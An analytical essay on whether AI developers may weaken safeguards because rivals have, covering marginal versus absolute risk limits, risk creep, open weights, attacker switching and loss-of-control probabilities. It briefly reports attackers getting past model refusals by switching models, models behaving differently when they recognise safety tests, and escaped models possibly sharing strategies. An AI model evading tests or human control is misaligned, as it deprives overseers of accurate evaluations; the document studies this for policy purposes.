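| Anthropic, 2026: marginal risk | High risk across the industry, and a decision that relies partly on Anthropic's small share | May go ahead, with extra approval if marginal risk plays a major role | Comparison with competitors, its role, benefits and advocacy |
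| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has a "High" or "Critical" model without comparable safeguards | May adjust safeguards if overall risk does not rise meaningfully and they stay stricter than the other developer's | The change, and information showing that its safeguards are stricter |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Similar public models have weaker security | May adjust the security level | — |
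| Meta, February 2025 | The threat scenario could occur without this particular model | May treat the model as below its critical threshold | — |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Existing tools, including open-weight models, offer similar capabilities | May judge that the model adds less capability | — |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research or existing tools offer similar help | May judge that the model adds no material help | — |

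### The argument against stopping alone

Suppose a careful developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others continue to train and release models with weak ones. Anthropic argues in version 3.4 that the least careful developers would then set the pace. The careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and to work for the public benefit, and the world could end up less safe than if that developer had continued. Anthropic says that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

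In 2024, Anthropic argued that weaker safeguards would add little harm if a rival had already dropped its own. It now makes the stronger claim that a pause could itself increase the danger. For that to be true, the developer must be more careful than the companies that would overtake it and use its position to make AI safer. Its rivals must also continue when it stops, and whether they would is an empirical question.

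Even if all this is true, the argument mainly supports continuing to develop models. It does not justify dropping a safeguard that costs little and does not slow the developer down. Anthropic says it introduced its ASL-3 protections on its own at a reasonable cost, and version 3.4 commits it to maintaining or improving them. The argument applies most to safeguards so expensive or slow that a developer adopting them would lose its place among the leaders.

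Strict safeguards can also bring commercial advantages. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, and prepare a company for future regulation. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a pause in November 2026. But investors who welcomed a short delay might not tolerate a long one, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delays as costly.

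Conditional promises can also help developers coordinate. Suppose the five developers in the earlier example all publicly adopt a rule to hold back only if the other four do. If each expects the others to hold back, nobody releases a model and no harm follows, but if each expects the others to release, they all do and the group ends up with a loss. Both outcomes are consistent with the rule, and which one occurs depends largely on what the developers believe about one another. Appendix A addresses this by encouraging developers to show clearly that they are investing in safety, so that they do not enter a race by mistake.

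### Criticism of version 3.0

The same example shows a weakness of version 3.0. Under OpenAI's clause, a developer keeps its safeguards unless it finds that a rival lacks comparable ones, whereas under Appendix A, a developer has to delay only if it has strong evidence about its competitors. If the five developers knew nothing about each other, they would all hold back under OpenAI's clause, but none would have to under Appendix A. Version 3.0 thus changed what happens when the facts are unclear, and Anthropic expects them to be unclear in many cases. The example exaggerates the difference, since Anthropic also has safeguards that it plans to maintain regardless.

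Williams and colleagues warn that if many companies have clauses that keep safeguards in place until a rival weakens its own, a single defector could lead them all to lower their safeguards at once. They also argue that other industries use comparisons differently. A principle in European transport regulation, for example, sets a minimum standard by requiring a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing ones. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths.

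Some of the debate is about whether the old promise was ever firm. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change that presents its views as personal and not Anthropic's, points out that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. The warning is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke an unconditional promise. But Anthropic gave up the promise before the situation it feared had arisen, and the existing clause would still have let it respond to a careless rival later.

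In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) says that, on balance, it prefers a company that is honest about its constraints to one that leaves in place commitments it will not follow. GovAI also welcomes the new Risk Reports, though they depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. It worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding comparable transparency.

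By October 2026 the change had become part of a wider argument about whether Anthropic's conduct matched its warnings. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed it among his criticisms, objecting that version 3 abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when a developer cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied with examples of his own, including strict filters for biological questions, the delayed release of Mythos, support for a California AI law and a refusal to sell to companies based in China (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026).

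Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly for Anthropic, though he thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them. The decisions are good evidence that the company sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue, but they don't answer Calvin's objection, which was about what Anthropic would be obliged to do in a harder case.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, challenges the idea that Anthropic is the careful developer in the race. Its November 2026 statement condemned the company's work towards AI that can build itself. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary in Swedish, reports accompanying criticism from the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, who claims that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors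 that such work is their competitive advantage. If he is right, Anthropic helps create the competitive pressure that it cites as a reason not to stop alone.

### Whether anyone has used a competitor clause

It is unclear whether any developer has used one of these clauses to weaken its safeguards. OpenAI has promised to announce such a change, and Anthropic has to explain any reliance on marginal risk when it judges the industry's total risk to be high. At the other four companies, a comparison with rivals could affect a decision without outsiders finding out.

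Anthropic did not need to rely on an argument about its rivals if it could show that the absolute risk from its models was low. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

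Anthropic has since come closer to the situations in Appendix A. On 9 November 2026 it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet its threshold for automated AI research, although the company was uncertain about this. The next day it said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. The filing, as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), based this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what the company had observed from current models.

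The two statements are compatible, but they leave it unclear whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will have one imminently. Even if it does, the commitment for a company in the lead applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Techkoll relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, but Techkoll doesn't say which part. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was considering a further revision to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

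On 30 November Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he called this a proactive step and not a response to a particular danger. The company will use the time to move technical staff to safety work and improve its protection against theft. It will also wait 14 days before using newly trained AI for research on future models.

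UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects are continuing and Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January. The announcement is evidence against the fear that the company would never pause after dropping its promise to do so. But Anthropic chose both the length of the delay and the test for ending it. Amodei considers voluntary measures insufficient and wants the law to require companies to take precautions.

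## The case for absolute limits on risk

Supporters of absolute limits hold that some risks are unacceptable whatever other developers do. Suppose a virus laboratory's security is so poor that it has a 1% chance each year of starting a pandemic. It could hardly justify continuing to operate by pointing to a second laboratory that is just as careless. Supporters apply the same reasoning to the most dangerous AI models.

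Williams and colleagues note that marginal reasoning occasionally appears in biosecurity. If several laboratories already work with a virus, the added risk from one more may seem fairly low, while work with a new pathogen would be harder to justify. But strict regulation covers all of these laboratories, so none can decide alone how much precaution is enough, whereas AI developers mostly write their own rules.

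Large developers have accepted the idea of an absolute limit, at least in words. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "deemed intolerable" unless the developer adequately reduced them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, advises companies and governments on how to set such thresholds. Its definition of intolerable risk includes severe economic loss and harm to human rights, so it is broader than the list of extreme dangers in most safety frameworks.

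A threshold that sounds absolute can still depend on what rivals release. Meta's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to stop development if a model reaches the "critical" threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk. But under Meta's "uniquely enable" test, a rival's release could put the same model below that threshold.

### A limit on each model or on the total

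A developer can apply a fixed limit to each of its own models, for example by never releasing one that could guide a novice through building a biological weapon. A government or group of developers could instead limit the total risk from all available models.

If harm is substitutable, a fixed limit on each model also controls the total. In the earlier example of five developers, the first release causes all the harm, so a rule against releasing any such model keeps the harm at zero as long as everyone follows it. If harm is additive, a fixed limit on each model doesn't control the total. If each model may carry at most a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and twenty developers each release a model at that limit, the total risk is about 2% per year, assuming the risks are independent.

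A limit of 1% on total risk would rule out that outcome. But it would not require any particular developer to hold back, so someone would have to divide the permitted risk among the developers and enforce the shares.

Most precedents from other industries limit the risk from each unit, not the total. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A country that built ten times as many plants could therefore face a much higher total risk even if every plant stayed within the limit. The US aviation limit also applies per unit, in this case to each flight hour.

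A developer that uses a pre-AI baseline measures a difference in risk. The baseline becomes a fixed limit only if the developer also sets a maximum for that difference and keeps that maximum when rivals release their models. Anthropic's 2023 baseline was not a fixed limit, for example, because its competitor clause let the required safeguards depend on other developers.

To measure total risk, researchers would need to compare a world without AI to a world with all the available models, not just one. Hong and colleagues made a similar comparison for one danger in their laboratory trial.

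### Risk creep

The main argument for absolute limits is that marginal judgements allow risk creep, in which total risk grows through many increases that are each small enough to accept. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges this danger, although several of its members use marginal comparisons. It also warns that an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

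Suppose a developer may release a model if it adds no more than 5% to the risk from the models already available. If every release uses the full allowance, total risk after *n* releases is 1.05ⁿ times its original level. The table compares this with a rule that allows each release to add 5% of the original level.

| Number of releases | Total risk if each adds 5% of the current level | Total risk if each adds 5% of the original level |
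|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 times | 1.05 times |
| 4 | 1.22 times | 1.20 times |
| 10 | 1.63 times | 1.50 times |
| 30 | 4.32 times | 2.50 times |
| 50 | 11.47 times | 3.50 times |

Under the first rule, each increase raises the level from which developers calculate the next, which is why Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as a baseline could lead to "exponential growth" in risk. Stating the allowance in absolute terms slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

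The speed also depends on the number of developers. One company that releases two models a year takes fifteen years to reach thirty releases. If each company keeps that pace, five together take three years, and ten take a year and a half.

A developer can also get past the limit by taking smaller steps. A single model that adds 20% would break the 5% rule, but four successive models that each add about 4.7% would all pass and raise total risk by the same amount. This can happen without any intent to evade the rule, since companies often release modest upgrades for ordinary commercial reasons. An annual limit on each company's increase would prevent one company from splitting a large step. But if ten companies could each add 5% a year, total risk could still rise by 63% in the first year.

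Steps of this size are also too small to detect. Even the trial by Hong and colleagues was not precise enough to distinguish a 5% increase from none. Thirty developers could each compare a new model with the one before it and honestly report no detectable change. By then the total would be more than four times the original level, and a comparison with that level would be much more likely to detect the difference. Developers therefore have a practical reason to keep a fixed baseline, even if they also compare their models with current rivals.

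The 5% figure is invented, and nobody has measured total risk well enough to show that it is growing in this way. Many releases may add no risk, and society's defences can improve. If those defences reduced risk by 3% after each release, thirty releases would multiply total risk by about 1.7 instead of 4.3. Even a fourfold increase may be tolerable if the original risk was tiny.

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about specifying a baseline. They recommend that developers name the baseline, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and be ready to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Better reporting alone may leave developers with no agreed way to reduce a rising risk.

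### When several developers could cause the same harm

A small share of a very large risk can still be unacceptable. If ten developers together created a 10% chance of human extinction, an equal share for each would be 1%. Few people would accept a 1% chance of extinction from one company's product.

But equal division can overstate the risk one developer adds, because the harms overlap. If either of two models could cause the same catastrophe, the second makes no difference in cases where the first would have caused it anyway. The next table shows the effect for three developers whose risks are independent.

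| Chance that each developer causes a catastrophe | Total chance with two developers | Total chance with three developers | Added by the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.99% | 2.97% | 0.98 percentage points |
| 10% | 19% | 27.1% | 8.1 percentage points |
| 80% | 96% | 99.2% | 3.2 percentage points |

When each risk is small, the third developer adds almost a third of the total, so equal division is a good approximation. When each risk is 80%, the third adds only 3.2 points, because a catastrophe is already very likely without it. That is less than it adds in the 10% case, although the world is in much more danger. A developer that looked only at its own addition could find the small number reassuring.

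Real risks are unlikely to be fully independent, since developers use similar technology. If they all relied on the same flawed safety method, a third developer might add even less risk than the table suggests. But a third developer could also push the first two to take more risks, which the calculation leaves out. Overlap weakens the claim that every new model adds a full share of risk, but it doesn't make the total risk acceptable. Whether a developer shares the blame for harm that would have happened anyway is a separate moral question.

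### Why open weights make increases permanent

If a company withdraws a closed model that proves more dangerous than expected, total risk can fall, and so can the baseline that other developers use. With an open-weight model, the company can remove the original download page, but it can't delete the copies people have kept or passed on.

When harm is substitutable, total risk depends on the most dangerous model people can obtain. If that model is closed and its developer withdraws it, the risk drops to the level of the next most dangerous one. If it is open, the risk cannot fall, and later releases can raise it.

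Z.ai's GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of tasks on one of Anthropic's tests, while Z.ai's previous model scored zero. The developer of another open model could now use 4% as its baseline and describe a result of 5% as a small change, even though it would be a new ability compared with Z.ai's previous model.

Raman and colleagues therefore reject justifying an open release by comparing it with the previous one, a practice they call a "slippery slope". They accept that comparisons with other models can be useful, but not as the only test. Their argument is stronger for open models than for closed ones, because a developer that wrongly judges a closed model safe can still correct the mistake.

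Raman and colleagues also recommend lower thresholds for open models. A company that would normally worry about a model matching a human expert in a dangerous field might stop an open release at halfway to that level. This leaves room for dangerous abilities that the company's tests missed or that users might add through further training. As computing power becomes cheaper, more people can afford such training, so the risk from the same weights can rise after release. For some thresholds, the researchers would not count the model's built-in safeguards, since users can often bypass them or train them away.

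Published weights are permanent, but they may become less useful to attackers over time as software companies fix the flaws the model can exploit. This is less reassuring for biological weapons, because society usually takes longer to develop and distribute a vaccine than to update a browser. A developer that expects defences to improve could also wait until they have before publishing the weights.

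### Comparing new models with an old world

One objection to a fixed baseline is that it becomes harder to test against over time. To measure how much AI helps a novice today, researchers need a group of people working without it. But web searches now often return AI-written answers, and people who have learned from chatbots keep that knowledge when working without them. Hong and colleagues still ran a control group without AI tools in 2025, but doing so may get harder each year.

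The Frontier Model Forum points out that the world also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment has become cheaper since 2023, a biological attack may be easier even without a language model. A developer that measured its new model's risk against a 2023 baseline could then attribute to the model a risk that came from the equipment.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by estimating what would happen today without AI, using historical records and expert review as in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. This doesn't require volunteers who have never used a chatbot, and analysts can update their estimates for changes such as cheaper equipment. The weak point is expert judgement, because as AI becomes part of ordinary work, specialists will have less recent experience of how attackers manage without it. Rare catastrophes also leave few records to check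 their estimates against.

A developer can avoid comparing its model with rivals' models by setting a fixed limit on what the model can do, for example that it must not be able to complete a particular cyberattack without help. The developer can then repeat the same test on each new model, whatever rivals have released. But Tse and colleagues warn that models increasingly behave differently when they recognise a test. A model could therefore appear to stay below the limit only because it recognised the test.

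### Blocking models that add nothing

A fixed limit can also block a model that would make little or no difference, such as the fifth developer's in the earlier example. Tse and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an open model only reproduces abilities already cheap and easy to get.

The Frontier Model Forum also argues that developers might be unable to keep to a fixed standard unless the whole industry adopted it. Its members have a commercial interest in this argument, but a limit that only careful companies follow could leave total risk unchanged.

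Making an exception for models that add no risk would remove this drawback, but it could also bring back risk creep. A developer usually can't show that its model adds no risk at all, only that tests found no clear difference. If that were enough for an exception, developers could exceed the fixed limit through a series of releases that each add too little risk to measure.

An exception is easier to defend when a new closed model matches an existing open one. The open model will remain available, so blocking the closed one may prevent little misuse, and the closed model's developer can withdraw it if the comparison turns out to be wrong. If both models are closed, the existing model's developer might withdraw it or improve its safeguards. The new model would then need stronger safeguards too, or it would become the easiest way to cause the harm. The argument for an exception is weakest when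 a new open model matches an existing closed one, because the open release would make permanent a risk that the closed model's developer could still have reduced.

The Forum suggests a compromise in which developers promise to keep their safety standards at least as strict as those of the current AI ecosystem and to share enough information for others to check. But if standards across the ecosystem fell, developers could lower theirs too without breaking the promise, so it would not set an absolute limit on risk.

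### Who decides what is acceptable

Absolute limits require someone to say how much risk is too much. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that AI safety frameworks lack clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk and for linking a model's capabilities to those levels. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* contrasts this with mature safety-critical industries, most of which judge systems against acceptance criteria they set in advance.

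Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes regulators as the most legitimate people to set such limits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, does not claim the final decision for developers either, and says it requires public discussion and appropriate governance. Raman and colleagues propose that governments set acceptable levels of harm, that civil society and independent researchers help assess wider effects, and that developers be responsible for staying within the limits.

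Koessler and colleagues identify three choices that measurement cannot settle: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much safeguards should be allowed to cost, and what to do when the estimates are uncertain. Weighing harms against benefits is especially difficult in biology, where abilities that help scientists discover drugs may also help someone make a weapon. If a regulator allowed no added risk, some of those drugs might go undiscovered.

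Once someone has chosen an acceptable level of risk, developers can use it to set capability thresholds. Suppose 20 groups a year try to carry out a certain attack and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. That gives an average of one success every 500 years. If a regulator decides that society should accept at most one every 250 years, AI must not more than double each group's chance of success. Developers would then identify the capabilities that would help attackers that much, and they would require stronger safeguards before any model reached them.

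The calculation also shows why a capability threshold can become outdated. If AI encourages 40 groups a year to try, total risk reaches the limit even though no group has become more likely to succeed. Any further help would push risk above the limit, so developers would need a lower threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* criticises current thresholds for often neglecting such outside factors.

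Because estimates like these are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend using them to inform decisions but not to determine them. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that a higher risk is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, so outside checks are still needed.

Whether a model passes an absolute limit can depend on how the regulator handles uncertainty. Raman and colleagues say that a developer could compare the limit with either its average estimate or the upper end of the plausible range. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the pooled estimate was that language models made success 1.4 times as likely, with an upper end of 2.62. If the limit were a doubling, the models would pass on the average estimate but fail on the upper end. When the range crosses the limit, Raman and colleagues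 recommend a larger study to narrow the range. That could take months, and a regulator might reasonably allow a restricted release of a closed model in the meantime. The developer of an open model would have to finish the study first, because it could not recall the published model if the result were worrying.

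## Does a second similar model add risk?

A developer's claim that its model adds little risk because similar ones exist is more plausible for some harms than for others. An attacker looks for the model that helps most, so a second one with the same abilities may make no difference. The claim is less plausible for accidents, because people use whichever model they have, and for a model that escapes its developer's control, because it may do harm without anyone having chosen it.

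### Three conditions for misuse

Misuse is substitutable if attackers can freely choose the model that helps them most. Suppose an available model gives an attacker a 2% chance of carrying out an attack. If ten more models each give the same chance, the attacker still picks one, and the chance stays at 2%. A model that gave the attacker a 3% chance would increase the harm.

Williams and colleagues list three conditions for this reasoning to work. They consider a company that lowers its safeguards to the level of a rival whose model is equally capable. Misuse stays the same only if all three hold:

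1. Bad actors know about the rival's risky model. Williams and colleagues call this questionable, because information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon might turn to a better-known model, and would be more likely to succeed if its developer had dropped its safeguards.
2. Bad actors can switch to the rival's model cheaply. This is also questionable, though the cost is probably low in most cases. Some models need more computing power or are harder to set up, and moving from a closed model to an open one can be relatively difficult.
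3. Bad actors gain nothing from using both models. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold, because models can have different strengths.

The first two conditions can hold for some attackers and fail for others. Suppose 100 people want to carry out an attack and one unprotected model could help them. If 70 of them know about the model and can use it, a second company that removes its safeguards could help up to 30 more. That would increase the number of attackers with help by up to 43%, even though the two models are identical.

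Two equally capable models can also pose different risks if one is easier to obtain. *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, a study by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that the risk of malicious use rises as access to a model and its components widens.

### What attackers know about the models they use

Attackers often choose well-known commercial products. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) found that both criminals and state-backed hackers continued to use commercial models, although underground sellers offer their own AI tools. According to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, some sellers had passed off public models with disabled safeguards as purpose-built attack software, so buyers may not know which model they are using.

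Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar deception. A group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their account details. The customers were not necessarily criminals, but the case shows that buyers may ask for a model by name and be unable to tell whether they got it.

Investigators can have the same difficulty. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a criminal group with a working exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and was highly confident that an AI model had helped create the exploit. The researchers did not believe the model was Gemini, but they did not identify it.

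These cases support the doubt about the first condition, but they don't show how often an attacker overlooks a riskier model that would have been more useful. A developer would need to know that to estimate the effect of lowering its safeguards.

### Whether attackers switch

Some attackers switch to another model when one refuses. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, draws on records of attackers' conversations with AI models, which the attackers had left on computers. One attacker gave up on a restricted model and switched to an unrestricted version, which completed the task without refusing.

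But most of the attackers in the study could get a model to comply without any sophisticated technique, and Talos found this across different models and platforms. If a company's safeguards are that weak, weakening them further may add little risk, whatever its rivals do. That small difference would not show that good safeguards are pointless, and the company would have a reason to improve its own.

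In July 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a hacking campaign that may be another case of switching. A Chinese-speaking attacker used DeepSeek's model to find targets and start attacks without human intervention, and configured several other models in parallel. Forkast reports that the attacker had also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and chose DeepSeek because safety controls at Anthropic and OpenAI blocked the offensive work.

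Cybersecurity Dive gives a more cautious account. It reports that the attacker tried Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex only to a limited extent, and that an attempt to exploit one software flaw with DeepSeek failed. Unit 42 attributes the campaign's confirmed impact to manual work by the attacker. So even if the safeguards pushed the attacker towards DeepSeek, the case doesn't show that DeepSeek was an equally good substitute.

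Other attackers have worked hard to obtain a particular model. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal operation that attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and it tried more than a dozen ways to get it, without success. The attackers presumably expected that model to do something the available ones could not.

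Stealing access to a model is weaker evidence that an attacker prefers it. A stolen key (the code that lets software use a company's model) gives a criminal free computing power and something to sell. It also makes the attack look like the work of the key's owner. An attacker might therefore use Claude only because the victim had a key for it, and would have used another company's model if the victim had been that company's customer.

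How easily an attacker can switch models also depends on how they have set up the operation. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed a hacking group linked to China using software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. The group also used a tool that gives different models compatible interfaces, which should make it easy to switch between them. The Android malware PROMPTSPY, however, sent its requests to one specific Gemini model. Its operators could replace their Gemini keys remotely, but moving to another company's model would probably have required new code.

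Between December 2025 and August 2026, the attackers in Anthropic's cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, which involved distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Its safeguards and access limits may explain this, but it may also have failed to detect other misuse.

Attackers stole personal records and company data on a large scale even with the less powerful models. They have many models to choose from for such work, so one more of similar ability probably adds little risk. This reasoning is less reliable for tasks that only a few leading models can do, because attackers may have no substitute, as the failed search for an unreleased Claude model suggests.

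### Using several models together

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found in 2024 that attackers can combine models to do harm even when each model is safe on its own. Later reports show that attackers do use several models, but don't show how much they gain from it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company was increasingly shutting down operations that seemed to use more than one model. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), these operations usually planned with ChatGPT and carried out the plan with other models. A propaganda operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts for what appeared to be another company's video model. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine an automated phishing system they wanted to run on DeepSeek.

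OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation, and gives a Chinese influence operator as an example.

However, a text model and a video model do different jobs. The propaganda case shows that attackers benefit from a variety of AI tools, but it provides little evidence about whether a second text model would have helped them. The phishing case is more relevant because ChatGPT and DeepSeek can both write text and code.

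Anthropic reported another case in which a French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties and media in spring 2026. The hacker's system included AI agents that checked findings from different models. Two equally capable models can be useful together if they make different mistakes, because one can catch what the other misses.

The security company Deepwatch describes a hacking campaign that used DeepSeek for reasoning and Claude Code for carrying out commands. Analysts attributed the campaign to Chinese state-sponsored hackers. The attackers apparently benefited from combining the two products. But Claude Code is a program that lets a model operate a computer, so using it doesn't prove that they also used a Claude model.

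The evidence from Google points to another condition, that attackers can already use the risky model as much as they want. Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers registering accounts automatically, exploiting free trials and pooling accounts to get around usage limits. If such limits hold an operation back, a second model helps simply by adding capacity. The extra capacity matters most for phishing, fraud and other crimes where the harm grows with the number of attempts. It matters less once a suitable open-weight model exists, because attackers can run that model as much as their hardware allows.

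All of this evidence is limited by what each observer can see. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic can observe misuse only of its own models, while more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other companies' models to avoid being watched. Reports from large developers therefore probably understate the use of open models. Anthropic also says it selected its most notable and novel cases, so they are not a sample of ordinary misuse. Talos is not limited to one developer's models because it studies attackers' own records, but it sees only attackers who were careless enough to leave records behind.

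### Accidents and the number of users

The reasoning about attackers does not apply to accidents, where the harm depends on how many people use each model and how often it fails. Besides bad health advice, Williams and colleagues mention help with suicide attempts and damage to users' mental health. They do not estimate how often such harms occur, so the numbers below are invented.

Suppose a new model gains 50 million users and causes one serious accident per million users each year, or 50 a year. The harm it adds depends on what those people were using before.

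| What the 50 million people used before | Accidents a year before | Accidents a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0 | 50 | +50 |
| A safer model (0.2 accidents per million users) | 10 | 50 | +40 |
| An equally risky model (1 per million) | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A riskier model (2 per million) | 100 | 50 | −50 |

The premise holds in the third row, where the new model only takes users from an equally risky one. In the fourth row, the release reduces harm. A developer that wants to rely on either case needs evidence about where its users will come from, which a rival's test scores don't provide.

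The result is clearer when a company lowers the safeguards on a model it already offers. If its 50 million users stay and the annual accident rate rises from 0.2 to 1 per million users, accidents rise from 10 to 50 a year. This is true even if a rival's model was already just as risky, because these people were not using it. A competitor clause that lets a company copy a rival's weaker safeguards would therefore almost always increase the total harm from accidents.

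Williams and colleagues think structural harms might also grow with each deployment of a risky model. These harms arise from how AI changes institutions and incentives, and they can affect people who don't use AI. The premise is harder to test for structural harms, because nobody can count the victims of a changed incentive as they might count accidents.

### Loss of control with several models

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Here each model may be a separate source of danger. If a model has a probability *p* of causing such an event, the probability that it doesn't is 1 − *p*. With *n* models that fail independently of one another, the probability that none of them causes an event is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that at least one does is therefore:

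1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Williams and colleagues use the example of a 1% risk per model and say a second such model could double the risk. The formula gives 1.99%, slightly less than double.

The result changes if the models share a weakness. If all of them fail in the same circumstances, the chance of at least one failure stays at 1% however many models there are. The middle column of the next table shows an intermediate case. There is a 0.5% chance of a flaw that makes every model fail, and each model also has a separate 0.5% chance of failing by itself.

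| Number of models | Independent failures | Half the risk shared | All fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 1.49% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.4% | 1% |

The most realistic column depends on where the risk comes from. A training method that fails to give AI systems the intended goals would affect every company that uses it, so similar methods make shared failures more likely. But models trained the same way can still fail separately, for example because one company monitors its system badly or lets someone steal the weights.

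Developers may also be copying from each other. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of training their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. If the accusation is true, those models may have picked up some of Claude's weaknesses. That is only an indirect reason to expect Claude and these models to fail together, because a model trained on another's answers doesn't necessarily inherit the flaws that would make it escape control.

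A second model that fails whenever the first does seems harmless only if one failure would already cause all the damage. If ten models each have a 1% chance of failing, the average number of failures is 0.1 whether they fail independently or always together. If they fail independently, there is a 9.6% chance of at least one failure, and when there is a failure, usually only one model fails. If they always fail together, there is a 1% chance that all ten fail. The second case could be more dangerous if society can contain one escaped model but not ten.

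According to a suggestion by Williams and colleagues, several escaped models could also amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that one model's failure has no effect on the others. The suggestion is speculative, but if it is right, a second model could add more than its own 1% to the risk.

### Three developers and an extreme risk

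The order in which developers succeed can also matter. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a system capable of killing everyone. The first to succeed has a 10% chance of having made its system safe, in which case that system prevents any later one from doing harm. Otherwise, the first system kills everyone.

With two developers, the chance that at least one builds such a system is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. Multiplying by 90% gives a risk of 86.4%. The next table shows the same calculation for one and three developers.

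| Developers | Chance that someone builds the system | Risk of catastrophe | Added by the latest developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points to the risk, far less than a third of the total. It matters only if the other two both fail to build the system, which has a 4% chance. The third would then have an 80% chance of building it and a 90% chance of getting it wrong (0.04 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.0288).

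This small addition does not make the third developer's project acceptable. Each of the three developers can claim to add only 2.88 points of risk by assuming that the other two will continue. These additions total 8.64 points, but if all three developers stopped, the risk would fall by 89.28 points. If the third developer's withdrawal persuaded one other to stop as well, the risk would fall by 17.28 points.

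The small figure also depends on how likely the others are to succeed. When each developer's chance is small, there is little overlap, and the third developer adds almost a third of the total risk. A developer can therefore argue from overlap only if it believes its rivals are very likely to build the dangerous system without it.

Another assumption is that the first system determines the outcome. If a safe system could not prevent a later one from doing harm, each developer would have a 72% chance of causing a catastrophe (80% × 90%). The risk would be 92.2% with two developers and 97.8% with three, so the third would add 5.6 percentage points, about twice as much as under the original assumption.

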